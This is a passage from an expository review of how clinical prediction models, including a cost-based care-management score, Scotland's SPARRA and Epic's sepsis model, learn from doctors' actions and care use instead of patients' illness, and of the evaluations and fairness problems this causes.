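The COVID-19 pandemic offers another approach, because remote consulting and limits on hospital visitors changed who was present for reasons unrelated to patients' memory. If the third-party code or the word "informant" became rarer while dementia did not, models that rely on them would have begun to miss cases. Mentions of relatives could also have become more common. Mahmoudi and colleagues, working with notes from before the pandemic, chose telephone notes as the most promising place to look for caregivers, so more telephone consultations might mean more such mentions. The Colorado records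 run from January 2020 to November 2022 and include patients seen by telehealth, but Martin and colleagues pooled the whole period. Counts by month and type of consultation, starting a few years earlier, would show whether these entries became rarer or more common.

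## Stroke diagnoses and health spending: targets that record care received

The dementia models included doubtful features, such as a relative's presence at an appointment. Two American studies, both co-written by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer, trace a similar problem to the label. One predicts stroke diagnoses, which people can get only by seeing a doctor. The other examines a commercial score that hospitals use to decide who needs extra help. The score predicts the cost of a patient's care.

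### Sinusitis and colon screening as predictors of stroke

A headache or dizzy spell is usually harmless but occasionally a sign of a stroke, so emergency doctors would like to know which patients to scan. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, used the electronic health records of patients who visited a large academic hospital's emergency department. They used each patient's history before the visit to predict whether a stroke diagnosis would follow soon after it.

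The six strongest predictors were an earlier stroke, cardiovascular disease, an earlier accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding such as a benign lump, screening for colon cancer, and acute sinusitis. The first two are well-known risk factors for stroke, but the other four have no obvious link to it.

People with any of these four entries in their records go to the doctor a lot, which would explain why all four predict stroke. Other links are possible, but each would explain only one predictor. An injury can tear an artery in the neck, or a fall can result from a small stroke that nobody noticed. A doctor may blame the sinuses for a headache that has a more serious cause. Colon screening becomes routine in middle age, when strokes also become more common.

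That is Mullainathan and Obermeyer's own interpretation, whereas the dementia researchers never called their predictors shortcuts. Someone who has a colonoscopy on schedule and sees a doctor about blocked sinuses will probably also go to hospital when a hand turns numb. Someone who waits to see if the numbness passes may never get a diagnosis if it does. The model therefore learns the chance of a stroke multiplied by the chance that a doctor records it.

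In the title, "moral hazard" is the economists' term for people using more care because insurance pays for it, and "error" refers to doctors' misjudgements about whom to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that health data measure both the features and the outcome imperfectly, and that a model trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

A hypothetical hospital shows how using a model could magnify the gap in diagnoses. Suppose 20 strokes occur among 1,000 heavy users of care and 20 among 1,000 light users, and doctors diagnose 18 of the strokes among heavy users and 14 of those among light users. A model trained on these diagnoses gives heavy users a risk about 1.3 times as high. If the hospital then moves some scans to patients with high scores, doctors might diagnose 19 strokes among heavy users and only 12 among light users. The next model would learn a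 ratio of about 1.6, although the two groups still have the same number of strokes.

The argument is persuasive, but the paper is only five pages long and has no independent measure of who had a stroke. It infers care-seeking from how odd the predictors are. Missed diagnoses can also explain only limited differences in recorded risk, because severe strokes are hard to overlook. If doctors caught 95% of strokes in heavy users of health care and 80% in everyone else, recorded risk would differ by a factor of about 1.2. Larger differences would require a wider gap in detection or a real difference in health.

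According to MPR News' *ER docs more likely to miss signs of stroke in young* (2014), nearly 13% of people admitted with a stroke had been to an emergency department in the previous 30 days. Some of those visits were probably for a stroke or a warning of one, but others may have been unrelated, so the share of these patients whose stroke or warning signs doctors missed is probably lower than 13%. The figure also leaves out anyone who had a mild stroke and never came back.

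Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, provide better evidence from Florida that testing affects the label. Missed strokes often become apparent later, and they used this to study how often doctors missed them. Doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, and less frequent testing accounted for most of the gap. This supports the part of Mullainathan and Obermeyer's argument that concerns doctors. It is weaker evidence about patients who stay at home, since everyone in the Florida data had reached an emergency department.

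Brain scans of a random sample of people, whether or not they seek care, would directly test the care-seeking explanation. Many old strokes, including undiagnosed ones, leave scars visible on MRI. If colon screening and sinusitis predicted these scars as well as they predict diagnosis codes, the care-seeking explanation would be wrong.

### A score for extra help, trained on cost

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use a commercial score to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using the scores and health records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539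 who identified as white.

The score's manufacturer had trained it to predict a patient's total medical costs over the coming year from insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs. Race was not among the features. At this hospital, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. For patients above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors whether to enrol them.

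Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the score works as a prediction of cost for both groups. In a later talk, Mullainathan (2021) stressed that the score was also well calibrated by race for use of care. An audit that compared predictions only with recorded costs would have found little wrong.

The researchers compared the scores with illness instead. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 among white patients. At a given score, Black patients also had more signs of poorly controlled illness, such as higher blood pressure and worse blood sugar. These measurements don't depend on how thoroughly a doctor enters diagnosis codes, although someone still has to take them.

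The gap arises because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care. A patient who can't take time off work for a specialist appointment generates no bill for it, so a model trained on bills scores that patient as healthier. A Black patient therefore has to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same score.

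To measure the effect on who gets help, the team simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Those figures come from a simulation that used the patients' actual illnesses, which a score has to predict, though people often cite them as the result of replacing the label. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of features, again excluding race, and changed only the label.

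| Label | Black patients' share of the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

About 12% of the patients were Black, and the model trained on total cost gave them only a slightly larger share of the top group. The model trained on illness nearly doubled that share. Part of the remaining gap to 46.5% is probably due to the features, because a model that predicts illness from claims still has less information about people who have had less care.

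The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to the University of Chicago's business school. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, this removed more than four-fifths of the bias.

### Replies to the cost study

News reports identified the manufacturer as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The company replied that hospitals should use cost as one of several pieces of information, and that the doctor's judgement mattered most. Doctors at the hospital studied did decide whom to enrol, and Obermeyer and colleagues found in its data that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, far less than changing the label did.

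In a commentary that *Science* published with the study, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin objected to describing the problem as Black patients "costing less". In her view, the health system spends less on them because it values them less. Her objection concerns the cause of the lower spending, which affects the choice of remedy. A new label changes who gets into the programme but not the unequal care that made cost misleading.

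The new label also has a technical weakness, because the number of chronic conditions counts only recorded diagnoses, and doctors miss many of these conditions. *Chasing the Missing Diagnoses* (Myerson, Colantonio and colleagues, 2017) describes diabetes, hypertension and high cholesterol as common conditions that often go undiagnosed. If doctors miss them more often in Black patients, the true gap in illness at equal scores is wider than 26%, and a model trained on the count still underestimates how ill those patients are. The count is a better label than cost, but it still has a weaker form of the problem in the stroke study.

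Even if a programme's only purpose is to save money, the relevant quantity is how much it would reduce a patient's costs, rather than the total cost. A patient who is about to have an expensive operation will have a high score, but extra visits from a nurse may save very little.

### Why deleting a feature does not repair a label

The two labels fail in different ways. A stroke diagnosis is meant to record the disease but misses some cases. A perfect system for finding strokes would fix this, but until one exists, nothing in the record shows which patients had a stroke that everyone missed. Spending records are nearly complete, but making them more accurate would not make spending a better measure of illness. This flaw is easier to demonstrate than missed strokes, because the same hospital records contain diagnoses and blood tests to compare spending with.

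Removing the features that look wrong, such as colon screening and sinusitis in the stroke model, would not correct the label in either case. At best, a model predicts the average of its label among patients with the same features. With fewer features, it predicts the average of the same label over a broader group of patients. The stroke label would still count patients with undiagnosed strokes as healthy, and the spending label would still count low spending as good health.

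The remaining features also tend to make up for the missing one. People who have colonoscopies on schedule have more prescriptions, blood tests and minor diagnoses, so a model can identify most of them without the colonoscopy record. For example, the cost score had no access to race but still underrated Black patients. Adding race would have changed little, because Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs.

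Deletion does help in one simple case. If colon screening affected only the chance of a diagnosis and were unrelated to anything else in the record, removing it would stop the model from ranking screened patients too high, though all the predicted risks would still be too low. In real health records, screening is usually related to other features.

Some developers instead require a model to treat groups equally. Under a common rule, equalised odds, the share of cases that the model flags must be the same in every group, and so must the share of non-cases. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* (Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues, 2021) shows that this rule can increase discrimination when the label contains errors.

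Suppose groups A and B each have 50 severe and 50 mild strokes, and a model flags 90% of the severe strokes and 50% of the mild ones in each group. It flags 70% of all strokes in both groups, which is fair. Now suppose doctors diagnose every stroke in group A but only the severe ones in group B. Among diagnosed strokes, the model flags 70% in group A and 90% in group B, so it seems to favour group B. If a developer tries to correct this by flagging fewer people in group B until its figure is also 70%, the model will miss more strokes in the group where doctors already miss the mild ones.

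### Scotland's SPARRA score: predicting hospital use on purpose

Sometimes a health service wants to predict use of care itself. SPARRA, short for Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission, estimates each person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Scotland has used it since 2006, and the country's public health agency calculates scores every month for almost the entire population. GPs can look up the scores and offer help before a patient needs to be admitted.

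In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2021) describe the fourth version, trained on the records of about 4.8 million residents. They inspected it with Shapley values, which average how much a feature changes the prediction when it is added to different combinations of the other features. Apart from the previous version's score and some features that summarise patterns of diagnoses and prescriptions, the strongest features were age, days since the last emergency admission, the number of past visits to accident and emergency (A&E), and the number of antibacterial prescriptions.

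A count of A&E visits is legitimate evidence in SPARRA, though it would be suspect in a stroke model. One person may keep going to A&E because of heart failure, another because nobody at home can help, and a third because they can't get a GP appointment. All three are likely to go again, and the hospital has to be ready for them whatever the reason.

If a person dies at home without an emergency admission, a label that counts only admissions would record a good outcome, and the model would learn to score people at risk of sudden death as safe. Liley and colleagues therefore counted any death within the 12 months as an event. Deaths without a prior admission made up 5% of all events.

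The most serious remaining problem is the treatment of people who have no contact with the health service. The previous version gave most of them no score, and the team left people without a score out of the new data. The excluded people had a lower rate of admission or death than those included (3.4% compared with 8.9%), but the group is so large that 3.4% is still a lot of people. A similar problem affects people who do have a score. The main features cover the previous three years, and when the records show no event of a certain kind, such as an outpatient visit, the value is set to twice the maximum period. That value is the same for someone who had no reason to visit a clinic and someone who couldn't get to one.

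Deprivation is harder to interpret. Living in one of the most deprived areas rather than one of the least deprived generally added as much to the score as 10 to 40 extra years of age. Twenty-year-olds in the most deprived tenth of areas had admission rates similar to those of 70-year-olds in the three least deprived tenths. The researchers warn against assuming that deprivation caused the difference, partly because the deprivation index includes a measure of health, and they note that people in deprived areas miss more GP appointments. A high score may therefore mean worse illness or less treatment beforehand. A manager planning beds doesn't need to know which, but a GP would want to know before offering help. The model can't separate the two, because Scotland does not collect GP consultation records centrally.

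Using a score can also make the model that replaces it misleading. Suppose patients with a certain condition have a 40% risk of admission, and GPs who see their high scores give them extra care that reduces the risk to 25%. A new model trained on these records estimates their risk at 25%. If it replaces the old one, GPs may withdraw the extra care, and the risk goes back up to 40%. Liley and colleagues suggest showing GPs whichever of the old and new scores is higher. This slightly worsens both ranking and calibration, but it helps patients keep the care that lowered their risk.

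Finally, an admission that can be predicted may not be preventable. Among the 50,000 people with the highest scores, the new version identified about 4,000 more who were later admitted than the old version did. To estimate how many admissions such gains could prevent, the researchers had to assume that 20% of admissions are avoidable and that these are as easy to predict as the rest. They also note that fewer admissions do not always mean better health. For example, long-term steroid tablets would keep some people with mild asthma out of hospital but would do them more harm than good.

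### Labels closer to the illness

A replacement label must depend less on the decisions in question, and sometimes the patient can supply one. Mullainathan described a study of knee pain in which Black patients reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients did. Radiologists' grades of arthritis explained only 9% of this gap. A model trained to predict the patient's own pain report from the X-ray, instead of the radiologist's grade, explained 43%. Some of the extra pain therefore seems to have a cause that is visible on the X-ray but that the standard grading does not capture, so a model trained on the grades could not have detected it.

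Test results could also serve as the target, but they exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) worked on this problem for heart attacks in *Diagnosing Physician Error*. According to slides by Obermeyer and Mullainathan, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, 98–99% of patients go untested. If a developer counted all of them as healthy, the model would learn to predict whom doctors test.

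At a 2025 meeting of NBER, an American economics research organisation, Obermeyer described the alternative procedure. Researchers train the model only on tested patients, using the test result as the label, and then use it to estimate everyone else's risk. Untested patients with a high estimated risk may be missed cases, but their doctors saw things that the record leaves out, such as how the patient looked, and may have had a good reason not to test. The researchers therefore follow these patients to see whether they later suffer the consequences of a missed heart attack.

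As a further check, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared hospital shifts in which doctors tested more patients with shifts in which they tested fewer. Patients arrive on one shift or another largely by chance, so the comparison shows how more testing affects similar patients. It confirmed that doctors were testing many low-risk patients while leaving some high-risk patients untested. This evidence is much stronger than the odd predictors in the 2017 stroke paper, but it took far more data and work to obtain.

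Researchers have also begun to train models to detect missed diagnoses. epocrates' *Using AI, simulations to detect missed stroke diagnoses in emergency departments* (2026) summarises a study that searched emergency notes for words associated with a missed or delayed stroke diagnosis 30 days later. The study found 11 such words, including "language", "motor", "sensory", "cranial nerve" and "coordination", and a model based on them performed well at two academic hospitals.

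This label is closer to what an emergency doctor needs, since it counts at least some of the strokes that were missed at first. But the words the model depends on name parts of a standard neurological examination. A doctor who writes them down has usually examined the patient's nervous system, presumably because something about the patient suggested a problem there. The model may therefore be detecting a suspicion that the doctor had but didn't pursue. It could also fail in a hospital whose note template prints those words for every patient.

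## Laboratory orders and sepsis alerts: predicting from the clinician's suspicion

A doctor who suspects that something is wrong usually orders a test before writing down a diagnosis. The order stays in the record with a time stamp, whatever the result. Researchers can therefore directly compare the order, a care-process feature, with the test result, a measurement of the patient.

### Normal blood counts at 4 am

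Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, made this comparison for 272 common laboratory tests at two large Boston hospitals. They used the records of all 669,452 patients aged up to 89 who had contact with either hospital in the year to July 2006. The outcome was whether the records showed the patient alive three years later. For each kind of test, they randomly picked one of each patient's tests from that year.

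They began by ignoring the test results. With age, sex and race held constant, having had the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups. Like colon screening in the stroke model, a cholesterol test seems to indicate that a patient keeps appointments.

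The team then built two models for each test, using patients who had taken it at least twice. Both models included age, sex and race. One also used the test results and any flags marking them as high or low, while the other used the hour, the day of the week and the interval between the two tests. For 174 tests, at least one of the models performed better than age, sex and race alone, and the timing model outperformed the results model for 118 of these (68%).

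The white blood cell count, which rises in many infections, shows how this can happen.

| White cell count | When the doctor ordered it | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Too low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Too high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% |
| Too low | At least a year after the last one | 97.4% |
| Too high | At least a year after the last one | 95.3% |

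Doctors rarely test anyone at 4 am unless they are worried, so patients with a normal blood count at that hour are, as a group, worse off than patients with an abnormal count in the afternoon. Many of the night-time patients were already in hospital, which explains part of the difference but not all of it.

Test results were still useful despite the 68% figure. For 127 of the 210 tests with enough repeat measurements, the best model used both results and timing. Much of timing's advantage comes from the interval between tests. When Agniel and colleagues used only one test per patient, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour of the day for 104. They also deliberately kept their models simple, with one kind of test in each. In a model that already includes a diagnosis of heart failure, the hour of a blood test would probably add less.

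### Predicting from the bill

A modern risk model uses thousands of entries from a patient's record, and its developers usually hope it learns from the patient's physiology. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) measured how well a model could predict without physiological data. They define clinician-initiated data as entries that result from a clinician's decision, such as a prescription, a referral or a non-routine test order. Test results are excluded because they depend on the patient's body.

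The team isolated such data by using hospital bills. A bill might list an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests (for heart damage) and an aspirin tablet, but it contains no test results, vital signs or notes. The team trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using charges from the first calendar day and demographic and admission details. They compared the networks' AUROCs with those of published models that had used full health records, including notes and results, from two hospitals.

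| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Models using only the bills achieved between 78% and 89% of the full models' margin over chance, even though they could have less data. For a patient admitted at 11:30 pm, they had half an hour of charges, while the full models always had 24 hours of data.

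Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over" clinicians' shoulders. They sensibly want developers to beat these figures before claiming that a model can guide decisions about individual patients. Their conclusion about existing models is less secure, because two different sources of information can rank patients similarly. A model trained only on vital signs and test results might also reach 0.89 for deaths, but the study did not include one. Charges also reflect more than clinicians' suspicion. A ventilator charge, for example, identifies a patient who is obviously gravely ill, and demographic and admission details alone accounted for most of the performance.

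The paper also describes how a model that relies on orders can mislead a doctor. Suppose a doctor orders a scan for a dangerous condition and stops worrying when the scan is normal. The model still reports a high risk because the scan was ordered. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why, which can start a feedback loop.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals want to be warned of sepsis before doctors would notice it. Epic Systems makes one of the most widely used warning systems. Its software holds the records of 54% of American patients, according to a company statement cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

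The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Its predictors include antibiotics, and the label it was trained on also depended on what clinicians did. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, partly from evidence that they have already started treating it.

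Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They replaced Epic's label with one based mainly on clinical criteria. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

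An Epic spokesperson disputed the study, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Singh accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and said the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and its onset.

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, and 660 of those flagged had already received timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation adds that 60% of the patients whom the model missed also received timely antibiotics. Together, these figures mean that the model flagged about 39% of the patients whom doctors treated promptly but only about 21% of the others, who most needed an alert. The alerts can't have caused the prompt treatment, because the study excluded stays in which staff could have received them. Either the model was picking up the doctors' actions, or the obvious cases were easy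 for both the model and the doctors to recognize.

### Counting only predictions made before doctors act

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tried to separate the model's ability to predict sepsis from the doctors' own suspicion of it. They studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. For each stay, they found the first order that suggested a doctor suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which tests for bacteria by trying to grow them) or a test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

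The evaluation gives each stay a single score, the highest one before a chosen cut-off. In a hypothetical example, a patient arrives at 8:00 with a score of 3. At 10:00 a doctor suspects an infection and orders blood cultures, and at 10:30 the patient receives antibiotics. The score rises to 9 by 11:00, and at 11:30 the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. Another patient never develops sepsis, and their score peaks at 5.

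If every score before 11:30 counts, the model ranks this pair correctly, 9 against 5, and gets credit for a warning half an hour ahead. If only scores before the first order count, it ranks the pair incorrectly, 3 against 5. The AUROC, the share of such pairs ranked correctly, falls as more pairs reverse this way.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | PPV | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
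| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Under the strictest rule, 5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, the same share as among all patients. An early alert therefore gave a doctor no information about the patient's risk of sepsis.

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has more than one cause. Before the first order suggesting suspected sepsis, patients are also less ill and their records contain less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders by the time of that first order, and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. By this rough measure, about 0.09 of the Epic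 model's 0.15 drop would have happened even to a model without order data, which leaves about 0.06 for its reliance on orders.

The AUROC below 0.5 also needs explaining, because a model that copies doctors should at worst perform at chance once their actions are hidden. The likely reason is that each patient was judged by their highest score. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, long enough for about 260 scores, and one high score was enough to make a patient look risky. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, long enough for only about 15 scores, and a doctor had usually ordered something before then.

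The AUROC also depended on which order the researchers used as the cut-off. It was 0.53 when they counted only scores from before the blood culture, and 0.61 when they counted only those from before the order for fluids. Kamran and colleagues point out that doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, and they interpret the overall pattern as a sign that the model relies on clinical intuition. Epic's model is proprietary, so they tested it from the outside by changing the cut-off. Retraining the model without antibiotics and orders as inputs would be a more direct test.

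Whatever the cause of the drop, the model gave no useful warning before doctors acted. But the strict rule assumes that an alert is useless once a doctor has ordered a test, which is not always true. A doctor may order a lactate test, get called to another patient and return two hours later. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reports on a randomised study in an emergency department at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, in which the first version's alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as to the treating clinicians. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, which found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion can evidently help if it reaches someone who didn't share that suspicion or if treatment is slow to follow.

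### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use, according to documents that the health news outlet STAT obtained and described in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, its spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, the same type of model as in the American dementia study. Its inputs still include care-process features, such as medication administration and procedures, alongside vital signs and laboratory values, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

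*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published evaluation. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model to their own patients. The researchers repeated Kamran and colleagues' check by moving the cut-off forward to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

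| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV when catching 60% of cases | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before the first order, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Median stay of patients without sepsis, in days | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

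The new version's AUROC drops by only 0.01 to 0.03 when doctors' orders are excluded. This improvement is good evidence that the model does more than repeat what doctors already suspect. The new version also performed better than the first at every site. But part of the difference from the 2024 result comes from the setting, since even the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on these encounters.

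The new study includes people who visited the emergency department and went home. Many of them are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis, and their visits are short, so the model has few chances to give them a high score. This could help explain why the two systems with the shortest stays have the highest AUROCs. Another possible explanation, offered by Wong, Currey and colleagues, is that these systems see more sepsis that began outside the hospital, which is easier to predict.

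Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version silently, without local tuning, during 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Scoring each stay by its highest prediction gave an AUROC of 0.86. They then evaluated the predictions hour by hour, using each patient's highest score from the previous two hours to predict sepsis within the next eight. The average AUROC was only 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated the common practice of muting alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

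Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got much higher AUROCs, 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local tuning may account for some of the gap. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay. Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis in their data began in the first 12 hours, so a model can look good in a pooled analysis partly by giving higher scores to everyone who has just arrived. Those higher scores don't help a doctor judge which of two new patients is more likely to develop sepsis.

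### Doctors' decisions in the new label

The consensus definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Evaluators working from records infer suspicion from an order for a culture together with antibiotics. A patient whose doctors never suspect an infection is therefore not counted as a case, however ill they are, as Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge. Their AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order measures how well the model predicts sepsis that doctors later recognised. Its performance on sepsis that nobody recognised is unknown, although finding those patients would be the best reason to have an alert.

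This also limits what the evaluations can show about fairness. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major differences by race beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. At the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, 3.9% of white patients' stays and 1.9% of Black patients' stays met the definition, and the AUROC was 0.84 for white patients and 0.89 for Black patients. White patients may have met the definition more often because they were older. But if doctors ordered fewer cultures for equally ill Black patients, as they ordered fewer tests in the Florida stroke study, the records would show the same low rate and the model would seem just as accurate. To find out, physicians would have to review a random sample of stays that includes patients who never had a culture.

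An alert can also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. The patient then meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis was no more common after the new version arrived than before. The silent run near Boston is also reassuring, because its scores could not have influenced anyone and its AUROC of 0.86 was in the same range.

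The definition may also set the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a study in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory and MetroHealth, the second version's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 and 4.2 hours before onset, which is late by that standard. But doctors on a busy ward are probably slower than doctors reading a tidy case description, and at all four health systems the typical correct alert still came before the first real order.

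### When ordering habits change

Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order a lactate test only when they are worried. They test 100 patients, including 40 of the 50 with sepsis. A model that uses only whether the test was ordered learns a risk of 40% for tested patients and about 1% for everyone else, and its AUROC is 0.87. The hospital then starts testing every patient with a fever. The patients are as ill as before, but staff now test 500 of them, including 48 of the 50 with sepsis. The true risk among tested patients is 9.6%, but the model still predicts 40%. Its predictions add up to about 205 cases instead of 50, and its AUROC falls to 0.74.

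Such rules are common. American quality measures encourage hospitals to treat possible sepsis early, and 38% of the lactate orders that Kamran and colleagues counted came from order sets (preset bundles of orders). The new rule would affect a model trained on test results less, because a high lactate level is a bad sign whoever ordered the test.

Evidence that this has happened to the Epic model is indirect. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. COVID-19 changed both which patients were in the hospital and what doctors ordered, so the episode cannot show which change was responsible. The paper adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched. In a nine-hospital study described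 in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model's first version did worse at hospitals whose patients had more sepsis, cancer and long-term illness. Differences between patients could explain that result at least as well as differences in ordering habits.

Training on local data should help with differences between hospitals. It does not protect a model from a rule introduced the following year.

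The second version still depends on orders in at least one way, because it has no reliable score for a newly arrived patient until someone has ordered a complete blood count and the laboratory has run it. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour without that test because they vary too much, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis encounters, depending on the health system.

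### Where a doctor's judgement is the right thing to predict from

Agniel and colleagues object to treating the effects of care processes as noise. A doctor who orders a blood count at 4 am has examined the patient, heard the complaint and compared it with hundreds of earlier cases. Most of that information enters the record only through the order, so a model that discards the order also discards the doctor's expert opinion. Sisk and colleagues made a similar argument for informed presence.

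The objection is right when the person using the prediction doesn't already know the clinicians' opinion. A manager who has to staff the wards doesn't know what 300 doctors are thinking, and a model that infers it from their orders is useful for the same reason that a count of past emergency visits is useful in SPARRA. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend such models for staffing, logistics and estimates for whole groups of patients. Researchers who compare treatments need to know how ill each patient was at the start, and Agniel and colleagues suggest estimating this from the timing of tests combined with their results. They also suggest that researchers using insurance claims, which often lack test results, could guess which results were abnormal from how soon doctors repeated the test.

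Even in these uses, a model built on orders underestimates the illness of groups that receive less care, as the cost score does. It also needs regular retraining as clinicians' ordering habits change.

The objection fails for an alert sent to the doctor who placed the order. It also fails for diagnosis in general, because whether a patient has an infection does not depend on what the doctor believes. Prognosis is different, because a patient's outcome depends partly on the treatment the doctor is about to give.

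Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also propose using order-based models at the bedside. One model would estimate a patient's risk of a blood clot from the doctor's actions after a lung scan, and another would estimate it from the scan itself. If the first estimate is low and the second is high, either the doctor has missed something or the scan model is wrong, and someone should take a second look.

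## Pneumonia deaths: a model that rated asthma as protective

Death is a more reliable label than a diagnosis code because hospitals rarely fail to record it. But survival depends partly on treatment, so a model trained on deaths can rate a dangerous illness as low-risk if doctors treat it well. In the best-known example, from a 1990s project, several models rated asthma as protective for people with pneumonia.

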